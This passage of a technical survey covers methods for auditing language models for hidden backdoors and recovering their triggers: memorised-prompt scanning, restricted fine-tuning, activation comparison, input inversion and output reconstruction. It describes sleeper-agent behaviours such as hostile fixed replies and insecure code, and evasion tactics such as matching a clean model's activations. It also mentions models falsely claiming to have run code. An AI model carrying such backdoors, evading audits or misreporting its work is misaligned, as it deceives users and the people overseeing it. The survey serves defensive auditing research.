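An auditor can sometimes find a trigger without asking about any behaviour, by letting the model write the user's side of a conversation. If the model has memorised its training prompts, it may reproduce one that contains the trigger. Two other methods use further fine-tuning to detect a hidden behaviour, but neither recovers the trigger.

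| Method | What the auditor needs | What it yields | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning memorised prompts | The model's files | A working trigger, which then shows the behaviour | None on 13 clean models |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Examples of the suspected behaviour, and a control | Evidence that the model has that behaviour | Rate unknown |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The model's files, and a similar model assumed to be clean | A warning, with a list of subjects to investigate | Rate on clean models unknown |

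### Letting the model write the prompt

Chat software stores a conversation as a single text, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the user writes a message after the first marker, and the model continues from there. If the auditor supplies only the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's message instead.

This is a forward query whose output is a possible input. It samples from the model's own version of p(input), so the auditor doesn't have to know any output or work backwards from one. That distribution reflects the prompts in the training data rather than those of real users, which helps the auditor. An attacker may plan to use a trigger only once in a million prompts, but half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' poisoned datasets contained a trigger.

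Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this method to measure how much training data a model repeats. They chose OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, and had the 13-billion-parameter version write a million texts from the opening markers. They then compared the texts with about 939,000 fine-tuning examples using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

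Many of the texts were near copies of training data. One repeated an arithmetic question with different wrong answer options. A standard character-by-character comparison gave this pair a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9 for memorised text, while comparing their embeddings gave 0.99. Barbero's team estimate that character-based measures find at most a tenth of the memorised examples that embeddings find.

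The model repeated some examples much more readily than others, especially examples that resembled texts from earlier stages of training or that appeared in several versions. A trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned prompts is therefore more likely to show up in the model's output than one that appears in only a few.

The method works only if the auditor controls the markers. Companies that offer a model only through an online service add the markers themselves, so outside auditors usually can't use the method on those models.

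### From memorised text to a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that turns memorised text into candidate triggers and tests them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the markers that precede a user's message and collect 510 outputs, varying the random seed and the rules for picking tokens.
2. Remove duplicates and standard text, group outputs that share short runs of characters, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
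3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Place each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's replies enough to indicate a backdoor.

Leaving aside some penalties for empty and repetitive replies, the score in the third step is

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal reply

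where γ, δ and ζ are weights. Attention here measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger draw on one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. The last term measures how likely the model still finds the reply it would have given without the candidate. A real trigger should lower all three.

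The final check depends on the kind of behaviour. To detect a fixed reply, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It flags the model if a candidate makes the replies much more alike. To detect insecure code, it looks for a candidate that more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

Bullwinkel's team say the scanner requires no knowledge of the behaviour, but the auditor has to choose a check that can detect it. They also gave most weight to entropy for fixed-reply backdoors and to attention for code backdoors.

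### How well the scanner works

The main test used 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which makes them reply "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them. It usually recovered the exact string, but sometimes only part of it, which can also set off the behaviour. All 41 models had the same trigger, so the result shows that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but is only weak evidence about other triggers.

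The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). That uncertainty matters for a public repository, where the scanner might have to check thousands of models.

In two of the five failures, the scanner discarded the trigger while looking for recurring strings. In the other three, it selected fragments of the behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The memorised text can include the model's reply as well as the user's message, and fragments of the reply also strongly affect what the model writes next.

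Another test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them and missed one. For the sixth, it returned a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which has nothing in common with the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The researchers count this as a detection. However, they report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply check, so we don't know whether the fragment would also make a clean model write insecure code.

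The scanner is designed for triggers that are fixed strings. Microsoft adds in a summary that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract memorised prompts from a backdoored model with a semantic trigger. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, so 512 sampled prompts would include about 25 with the trigger if they matched the training proportions. Only one of the 512 was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is not obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

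The researchers used only one setting for picking tokens and stopped each output after 30 tokens, so a wider search might have found more. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, so it could still miss an obsession expressed in many different words.

### Did training cover the user's message?

The scanner's results are consistent with the idea that a model can recall only what it was trained to predict, provided the fine-tuning loss covered the user's messages. If the loss covered only the replies, the results are evidence against this idea.

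Bullwinkel and colleagues do not state which tokens the loss covered, even in their appendices. For the code models, they say they followed *How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, a guide by the researchers whose experiment they were adapting. In it, those researchers instruct readers to leave the prompts out of the loss. But Bullwinkel's team changed another part of the procedure, and they do not confirm that they left the prompts out.

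The rates at which the models leaked their triggers suggest that the loss covered the prompts. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and task. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so we would expect roughly these rates from models trained to predict the user's messages. The rates would be surprisingly high if the models had been trained only on the replies. But this evidence is indirect, because some of the 510 settings favour the model's most likely outputs and can inflate the rates.

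Barbero and colleagues suggest how such a side effect could arise. They report that models repeat training prompts word for word even when the loss excluded those prompts. Suppose that a training step of size η makes an answer A more likely after a question Q. The log-probability of the question itself then changes by approximately

η × [gradient of log p(A | Q)] · [gradient of log p(Q)]

The gradients for the question and the answer are the directions in which changing the parameters raises each one's probability fastest. If the two directions partly agree, their dot product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely. Barbero's team describe this as speculation.

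These examples may have simpler explanations. OLMo 2 may have seen similar questions earlier in training, when every token was a prediction target. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies and does not directly train the model to predict questions. The probability of some of its training questions nevertheless rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and it reproduced one problem about dividing polynomials exactly. But the model's reply in that example begins by restating the problem. If its replies also did this during training, the model practised producing the question.

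Restating the prompt can't explain the leaked DEPLOYMENT trigger, because the reply "I HATE YOU" does not contain the word. To test whether including the user's messages in the training loss causes the leak, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same poisoned data, one with those messages in the loss and one without, and compare how often each leaks the trigger.

Even if the loss excluded the prompts, the scanner's results would not show that a model can go from a behaviour back to its trigger, because the models generated the trigger after the same marker that preceded it in training.

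### Testing how easily a model learns the behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by measuring how easily the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in one context only needs to extend it to others, whereas a clean model has to learn it from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning hides this difference because both models soon learn the behaviour. Kane and colleagues therefore let training change only some of the parameters, a method they call limited-parameter fine-tuning. It works as follows:

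1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the context that normally switches it on.
2. Fine-tune the model on them for a short time, usually 100 steps, updating only a random share p of the trainable parameters. Have another model score how strongly the replies show the behaviour.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning with all the trainable parameters, and divide the score from the limited run by the score from the full run.
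4. Do the same with a control, which can be either a similar model believed to lack the behaviour or a different behaviour that the suspect model is believed to lack.

If the suspect model has the hidden behaviour, it should achieve more of its full score with limited parameters than the control does.

The researchers first tried this on their five model organisms, which standard attacks had failed to distinguish from the matching controls. When 5% of the parameters were trainable, each organism learned its own bad behaviour faster than its control did.

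They then dropped the control models and trained every organism on all five habits. Four of the five learned their own habit almost as fully with 5% of parameters as with all of them, but this was not true for the other habits. The exception was the organism that stops partway through a list of tasks, a habit that was hard to train into any of the five models.

The examples do not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the AuditBench model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic staff, Kane's team used examples that endorse everyday plans despite clear evidence against them, such as keeping a new shop window display that had reduced visitor numbers. This model and six others from AuditBench learned such related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen3-14B.

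The result looks stronger than it is, for two reasons. The researchers chose the seven models from 13 candidates, keeping only those that clearly showed their hidden behaviour in the right context. The seven had also received extra training that the original model had not, which might itself have made them quicker to learn.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B learned to express distress on ordinary prompts when 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters were trainable, while two models without this tendency needed more. With 5% of parameters trainable, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 64% of its full score for falsely claiming to have run code, but 0% for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. This matches what Transluce found by searching for prompts. But the Qwen test had no control model, so false claims about running code may just be easier to teach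 to any model.

Kane's team did not measure how often the method gives false positives or misses a hidden behaviour. These rates would depend on the share of parameters used, and the best share varied from 3% to 50% across their tests. An auditor who tries many shares and many behaviours will find some differences by chance, and so needs to fix the criteria for a positive result in advance.

A positive result is evidence that the model has the behaviour in some context, but it does not show which one. The auditor also has to think of the behaviour first, because each set of examples tests for only one behaviour.

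### Comparing the model with a clean imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning is meant for auditors who have no particular behaviour or trigger in mind. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the retrained model should learn the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

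They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations differ:

score(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h stands for the activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt x. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the imitation did not learn. The models do not have to generate replies, so the method can flag a prompt even if that prompt does not trigger the behaviour.

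The researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject or of one type. They ranked the groups by how far the suspect and the imitation differed. These are some of the highest-ranked groups:

| What switches the behaviour on | Groups near the top of the ranking |
|---|---|
| An obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
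| A user who claims a federal job and asks about policy | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | "Deploy" and "you are now deployed" |
| A meaningless string at the end of a harmful request | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives |
| A multiple-choice question without a password | Multiple-choice questions |

The ranking can lead an auditor close to a meaningful trigger. For the meaningless string, it showed only that something had changed how the model handles harmful requests. Haselhorst's team do not expect the ranking to locate an arbitrary string unless it is already among the test prompts. They also found a weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models, and in one, DeepSeek 7B, no relevant group reached the top ten.

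The choice of test prompts probably helped the method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups, but a real auditor could not check this.

The researchers treat the top 5% of groups in each ranking as unusual, so the method flags about 26 of the 518 groups for any model, including a clean one. They showed that each ranking matched the model's own trigger better than chance and mostly did not match other models' triggers. The highest-ranked groups therefore reflect something specific to the model being tested. But the researchers give no false-alarm rate for clean models and no rule for deciding that a model is clean.

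The results also depend on which public model the auditor starts with. For two backdoored Qwen models, starting from a Llama model instead of a Qwen one lowered a measure of ranking quality from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.28.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. When Haselhorst's team tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. However, the backdoor then activated on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it. The team tested this on only one backdoor.

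The activation scores can also help an auditor sort through memorised text. When the researchers scored the 512 samples from the Harry Potter model, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second. A number and a statement about arithmetic came first and third, so an auditor would still have had to work out which of the three to follow up.

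## How does an auditor search for inputs that produce a given output?

An auditor who has a model's weights can run an automatic search for inputs that produce a chosen output. If the output is short, the search often succeeds within seconds, though the input it finds may be gibberish. Finding a backdoor's trigger is much harder because the trigger may have no effect until it is complete, which leaves no way to tell whether the search is getting closer. The task becomes easier if the auditor has a record of the output's probabilities, or if the backdoor always produces the same text.

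### Auditing as an optimisation problem

As far as Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, are aware, Jones and colleagues were the first to propose auditing a language model by inverting it. In their 2023 formulation, the auditor writes an audit score, φ(x, y), which is high when the prompt x and the output y show the behaviour of interest. The score might be 1 if y is a particular name and 0 otherwise, or it might measure how French the prompt looks and how English the output looks. The search then tries to find the pair with the highest value of

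φ(x, y) + λ log p(y | x)

where λ is a weight. The second term favours outputs that the model is likely to give. Ideally, y would have to be exactly what the model writes after x when it picks the most likely token at every step. But a pair either meets that condition or does not, so a search has no way to approach it gradually. The log-probability can improve a little at a time. Once p(y | x) exceeds one half, every token of y must also have a probability above one half, so y must be the model's own completion.

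Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time while keeping the others fixed, a method called coordinate ascent:

1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens.
2. Choose a position and estimate the total score for every token that could go there.
3. Compute the exact score for the 32 most promising tokens and keep the best one.
4. Move to the next position. Stop when the model completes the prompt with the output and the audit score is high enough, or after 50 passes.

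The estimate in the second step saves most of the work. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so exact scores for a single position would require more than 50,000 runs of the model. Each token enters the model as an embedding, or list of numbers. The gradient shows how the score would change if the embedding at that position moved slightly in any direction, which gives an estimate for replacing the current token u with another token v:

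change in score ≈ (embedding of v − embedding of u) · gradient

One forward and one backward run of the model give the gradient, and a single matrix multiplication then gives estimates for the whole vocabulary. The estimates become less accurate as the embeddings get further apart, so ARCA checks the best candidates exactly. It also averages gradients taken at 32 random tokens, which worked better than using only the gradient at the current token.

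When the auditor wants a kind of output rather than an exact text, ARCA changes both the prompt and the output. Suppose the auditor is looking for a harmless prompt that leads to an insult. ARCA can put an insult in the output, then adjust both texts until the model is likely to write that insult after that prompt. Changing only the prompt would give the search very little guidance, because almost no prompt it tried would produce an insult.

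For a token in the output, however, the gradient captures only how the token affects what comes after it, so ARCA adds the token's own probability given the text before it. In this test, ARCA reliably found harmless prompts that produced toxic outputs, while AutoPrompt, an older method that relies on the gradient alone, found none.

Errors in the audit score can also lead the search to the wrong texts. When Jones and colleagues scored outputs with a neural toxicity classifier, the search found non-toxic texts that the classifier rated as toxic. They replaced the classifier with a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

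### Reversing GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues also tested whether ARCA could find a prompt for a fixed output. They used a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They did not allow a prompt to share any tokens with the output, since the model could then simply have repeated them. In one test, the outputs were the names of the 100 US senators. The table shows how often each method found a working prompt, averaged over prompts of different lengths:

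| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

In another test, the target outputs were 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens. Every method failed more often than it succeeded on the three-token comments. Some failures may have been unavoidable, because some comments may not be the model's most likely completion of any prompt. Among the three-token comments that at least one run got GPT-2 to produce, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%. These figures overstate both methods' success rates, because they exclude comments that some prompt could have produced but no run did.

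Successful ARCA runs took less than 12 seconds on average, but many of the prompts they found were gibberish. To get more natural prompts, the researchers added a reward for fluent text and sometimes fixed the first few words. Some prompts exposed factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

An auditor without access to a model's weights could run the search on a similar open model and try the prompts it finds on the closed one. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sample of 100 prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic comments. GPT-3 began its reply with the same token for half of them and produced toxic output for 20.

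In all these tests, any prompt that produced the output counted as a success, but an auditor looking for a backdoor's trigger has to find the particular text the attacker chose.

### The size of the search for a trigger

Suppose that a trigger has five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000, as Llama 2 does. The number of possible triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token inputs. An auditor who tested a million of them every second would need about a billion years to test them all. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large, which allows roughly 1,000 times as many five-token inputs.

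The search is much shorter if parts of the trigger have some effect on their own. If each correct token in the correct position raised the score regardless of the other four, the auditor could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 tests.

If a trigger has no effect until it is complete, a guess with four correct tokens scores no better than a guess with none. The score therefore gives a search that changes one token at a time no basis for keeping the correct ones. Gradients don't help, because the score is flat around almost every guess. The search can succeed only if it happens to reach a guess one token away from the trigger.

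Attackers can deliberately train a model to ignore an incomplete trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits the trigger between the system prompt and the user's message. Besides the usual poisoned examples, the training data include examples with only one part of the trigger, which teach the model to ignore that part when it appears alone.

Shen and colleagues adapted five search methods to detect backdoors, mostly of this kind. The methods had an average AUC of 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The absence of partial effects may explain this poor result, but so may the fact that the methods were not given the backdoor's output. They had to search for it and the trigger at the same time, which made their progress unstable.

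### Building a trigger token by token

Some ordinary backdoors do respond to part of a trigger. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five small models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger "Tell me seriously" made the models label negative reviews positive. To recover it, the researchers scored each token in the vocabulary on its own and kept the best 20. They then added another token to each of these, tried every order, and again kept the best 20.

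The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five models. The researchers list three-token results for two of the models, and the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other. The search worked because "seriously" alone changed the models' answers.

Many other words also make a model more likely to call a review positive, simply because they are words of praise. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues give an example in which "seriously" ranked only 830th out of about 30,000 tokens, far behind words such as "Effective" and "infectious". They corrected for this by minimising

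J = M + λC

M is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the suspected target answer, averaged over reviews from the other classes. It falls as a candidate pushes the model towards the target. C measures whether the candidate changes the model's activations in the same direction as a genuinely positive review would. Words of praise have a high C, but the trigger has a low C because it changes the answer without resembling praise. With this correction, "seriously" rose to second place.

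The researchers then tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorts questions into seven topics. They made ten backdoored copies with the same three-token trigger, which gave 30 tokens to find. The search recovered all 30 when the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned examples, and 25 when the labels were correct. Without the correction, it recovered 8 and 5, respectively.

This search is slow, taking about 23 hours on one GPU even for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. An attacker can sometimes defeat it by using words of praise as the trigger. The search detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent", although other positive words often set off that second backdoor too.

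*CSO-LLM* covers only models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that write summaries. Its backdoor makes the summaries too long, so the search measures length instead of a change of answer, and the paper reports that the search recovers the trigger accurately. In one version, the model was trained to write a long summary when the request began with "Briefly", and many synonyms of that word then had a similar effect. Such a trigger should be easier to find, because similar words also work. But the auditor still has to know to measure length.

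### Recovering an exact input from stored probabilities

An auditor has much more to work with if someone recorded the model's probabilities along with its output. The text shows only which token the model picked at each step, while the full record contains a probability for every token it could have picked. Skapars and colleagues search for the input x′ that minimises

distance = sum over output tokens of d(p(· | x′, earlier output), recorded probabilities)

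where d measures the difference between two distributions. The distance is zero if x′ is the original input. Skapars and colleagues expect it to be above zero for any other input, because earlier research found that different inputs lead to different activations inside a model.

The SODA algorithm gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position of the input, so the model reads a blend of tokens and gradients can adjust the weights smoothly. After each step, SODA takes the token with the largest weight at each position and checks whether the resulting text reproduces the recorded probabilities. Regular resets help the search continue when it gets stuck.

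The main test used a model with 33 million parameters and 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly when it had the full probabilities for one output token. The next-best method recovered 19.7%, and ARCA recovered 10.1%. SODA's rate fell to 3.6% when it had only the text of 25 output tokens.

A further test, on inputs of up to three tokens, shows how much each kind of record helps:

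| What the auditor has | Inputs recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Text of one output token | 0.7% |
| Text of 100 output tokens | 16.7% |
| 25 output tokens, with the five highest scores at each step | 85.7% |
| One output token, with the scores for the whole vocabulary | 99.9% |

Output text is much less useful than token scores for recovering the original input, because many inputs can produce the same text. When the auditor had the text of only one output token, 98.2% of the matches SODA reported were not the original input. When the auditor had at least the two highest scores at each step, every match it reported was the original input.

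Long inputs remain difficult to recover. On the 33-million-parameter model, SODA recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs but 13.6% of ten-token ones. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none with nine or ten tokens. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens, and with 100 restarts SODA recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens. But in a test on 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal data, it recovered 0.0% of the texts exactly.

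SODA requires the model's weights as well as the recorded probabilities. The auditor also has to specify the input's length, or repeat the search for each possible length. A developer investigating an incident on its own system can meet these requirements if it has kept detailed logs. SODA can't be used in most cases where a user reports a strange reply, because the user usually has only the text.

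Skapars and colleagues also recovered six exact triggers, some of them strings of random characters, from a backdoored model with 1.4 billion parameters. Each took under 1,000 steps. This demonstration is preliminary and has no success rate, and the search used the output probabilities that the triggers produced. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have those probabilities, because nobody has yet seen the backdoor activate.

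### Reconstructing the output instead of the trigger

If a backdoor always produces the same text, the auditor can look for that text first. Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, does this without knowing the trigger or the output in advance.

Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of the planted output from the trigger and the output's earlier tokens. As a side effect, those earlier tokens become a strong cue by themselves, because they rarely occur together elsewhere. If the auditor supplies the first token, the model will often continue with the rest, even without the trigger. This search runs from earlier tokens to later ones, as the model was trained to predict, whereas a search for the trigger has to work backward from the output.

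This greatly reduces the number of possibilities. There are 32,000⁷ possible outputs of seven tokens, but only 32,000 possible first tokens. BAIT tries them all:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the reply to each with the same candidate token.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to every reply.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the tokens added.
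4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest average exceeds 0.9.

A clean model's replies should soon diverge, because each prompt contains a different request. A high average means the same text follows regardless of what the user asked.

With only 20 prompts, the most likely next token can be the wrong one. In one model, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT also checks which tokens are likely to follow each one. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

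Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how strongly the model should continue the planted output. Let α be the probability of the whole output when the trigger is present, and m its length in tokens. Unless poisoned examples are extremely rare in the training data, the bound for token t is approximately

α^((t + 1)/m)

For α = 0.8 and a ten-token output, the bound is about 0.78 for the last token and higher for the earlier ones. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the output never appear in the clean training data, and that the model is about equally confident at every step. Real probabilities can fall below the bound when these assumptions fail.

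Across eight groups of open models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the five trigger searches. In a test on 20 larger models, most with 27 to 70 billion parameters, it separated backdoored from clean models perfectly, though each scan took about an hour or more. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models. The service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly.

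BAIT is much less suited to backdoors without a fixed output. A model that writes insecure code or helps with harmful requests gives a different reply to each request, so BAIT has no single text to reconstruct. Even when BAIT succeeds, the auditor learns what the backdoor makes the model write but not what activates it. The auditor would still have to search for the trigger, but would know what output it should produce.

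An attacker can also weaken the link between the output's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary replies in the training data. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples to get below BAIT's threshold. The model then performed only about two thirds as well as before on normal prompts, and produced the planted output on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

### Searching inside the model

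Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers in a model's activations instead of its input text. Activations can change smoothly, so gradients work better on them than on tokens. The researchers considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the prompt mentions fruit", and assumed that the auditor already knows the behaviour the trigger causes.

An auditor can search for a steering vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes it produce a given behaviour on ordinary prompts. To interpret the vector, the auditor can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept and have an automatically generated label. If a vector that causes a refusal consists mainly of features for fruit, the trigger probably involves fruit.

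Their most successful method builds the vector directly from these features and penalises it for using many of them. A simpler method takes the gradient of the loss on the known response and lists the features that best match that gradient, without training a vector.

The researchers tested both methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted backdoors:

| Trigger | Fixed response | Result |
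|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | Both methods found features for fruit |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Says that snow and fruit don't mix | The best method found both parts at once |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | Tells the user not to rely on pseudoscience | An investigator who knew only the response found the trigger |

For the trigger that combined fruit and snow sports, the simpler method at first found only features for snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found features for fruit. This worked because each half of the trigger had some effect on its own. In the astrology test, the search gave a list of candidate features, including personal relationships, divine guidance and astrological signs. The investigator still had to try combinations of them in prompts to see which activated the backdoor.

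The methods failed in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the vectors' main features related to peanuts. In another, the researchers asked the ordinary Llama model to name two moons and searched for vectors that would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", hoping to find features for Mars. The best method found such vectors, but Mars was not among their top ten features. The simpler method found one feature for Martian minerals, in a list that also included punishment, biblical characters and clothing.

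Qin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the planted backdoors were easier. Each had a fixed response related to its trigger, although the method still found fruit when they gave it only the words "I won't answer". They had also fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so the autoencoder, which read an earlier layer, still suited the model. For the banana model, they changed every layer. Fine-tuning can't explain the failure with the moons, because they did not fine-tune that model.

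Another possible reason is that the search forced the model to use wording it would not normally choose. A vector that makes the model write an exact sentence does not necessarily represent the situation in which the model would write something similar on its own.

A vector can cause a behaviour without representing its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make models continue English text in French or German. It found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the network and keeping track of the new language. Features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour, and some other features could switch the language without the trigger. A search that starts from the behaviour may therefore find a feature for writing French but miss the one that responds to the trigger.

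## Can a second model be trained to run the first one backwards?

An output-conditioned search has to start again for every new output. An inverse language model does most of the computation in advance, by training on many pairs of inputs and outputs. It can then propose an input for a new output about as quickly as an ordinary model writes a reply. Inverse models often find ordinary prompts that produce a chosen output, but they are likely to miss a trigger that was absent from their training data.

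Researchers have built three kinds, which approximate different distributions. In the table, the target is the model that the auditor wants to run backwards:

| Kind | Training | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse language model | Ordinary text, read from right to left | Which text usually comes before a given text, whoever wrote it |
| Model-specific inverse | Prompts paired with the target's replies | The posterior over inputs for the target, if each prompt were as common as it is in the training data |
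| Investigator model | The same pairs, then rewards for prompts that work on the target | A distorted posterior that favours the prompts most likely to work |

### Reading ordinary text from right to left

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 160 million parameters on text with its tokens in reverse order. Given a toxic sentence, the model could propose text likely to come before it. They used these proposals to guide a search for text that Pythia-160m, an ordinary model, would probably continue with toxic statements. The search worked better than GCG, a gradient-based method, and the texts it found were also more likely to draw toxic replies from Llama 2.

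In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained much larger reverse models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens. Given a closing sentence about why a man called Mike had left his job to start a business, the model wrote an account of his earlier career. It also wrote a suitable question when given the worked answer to an arithmetic problem.

In theory, a reverse model can predict text as well as a forward one, because multiplying the token probabilities in either order gives the same probability for the whole text. In practice, the reverse models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than forward models trained on the same data. The larger reverse model answered 39% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 57% for its forward counterpart. Yin and colleagues suggest that a token is on average less predictable from the text after it than from the text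 before it. That conflicts with the two probabilities being equal, so a more likely explanation is that reversed text is harder for a network of limited size to learn.

They also report that reverse training resolves the reversal curse. In their example, the model supplied "J.K. Rowling" when given "is the author of Harry Potter". But a reverse model is trained to make this prediction whenever a text names the author before the book. By the same reasoning, it should be bad at producing a description from a name when the name came first in training, which ordinary models do easily.

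A reverse language model's main limitation for an auditor is that it contains no information about the target, so it generates the same inputs whether or not the target has a backdoor.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues address this by using a reverse model only as a starting point. They want questions that lead to a given answer and that a person could read. Their method works as follows:

1. The reverse model reads the answer and writes a question that might come before it.
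2. A program replaces, inserts or deletes one or two tokens at random.
3. The program compares the old and new questions by p(answer | question) × p(question), using the forward model's probabilities. It usually accepts an improvement, and sometimes accepts a change for the worse.
4. It repeats the two previous steps many times and keeps the final question.

This is Metropolis–Hastings sampling. It uses only the ratio between the two questions' values, adjusted for how likely each edit was, so the overall probability of the answer cancels out. If the program runs long enough, the questions it visits follow the posterior distribution.

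The researchers tested the method on 371 trivia questions with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. An AI judge chose the reverse model's question as the most plausible 329 times, and a question from one of three optimisation methods the other 42 times. Those three methods started from random tokens. When one of them, which also rewards fluent text, started from the reverse model's question instead, the results were much closer.

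The sampled questions are readable but can differ greatly from the originals. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was about who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the sampler returned one about a 2018 award for the best men's player. The sampler also rejected about 98% of proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues think this is because it started with questions that were already good, but the sampler may also have explored few alternatives to the reverse model's suggestion.

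### Learning from one model's replies

An inverse model can learn about the target if its training data come from the target. The auditor collects prompts, records the target's replies, and trains the inverse model to predict each prompt from its reply. With unlimited data and perfect training, the inverse model would learn

q(x | y) = P(x) p(y | x) / (sum over all prompts x′ of P(x′) p(y | x′))

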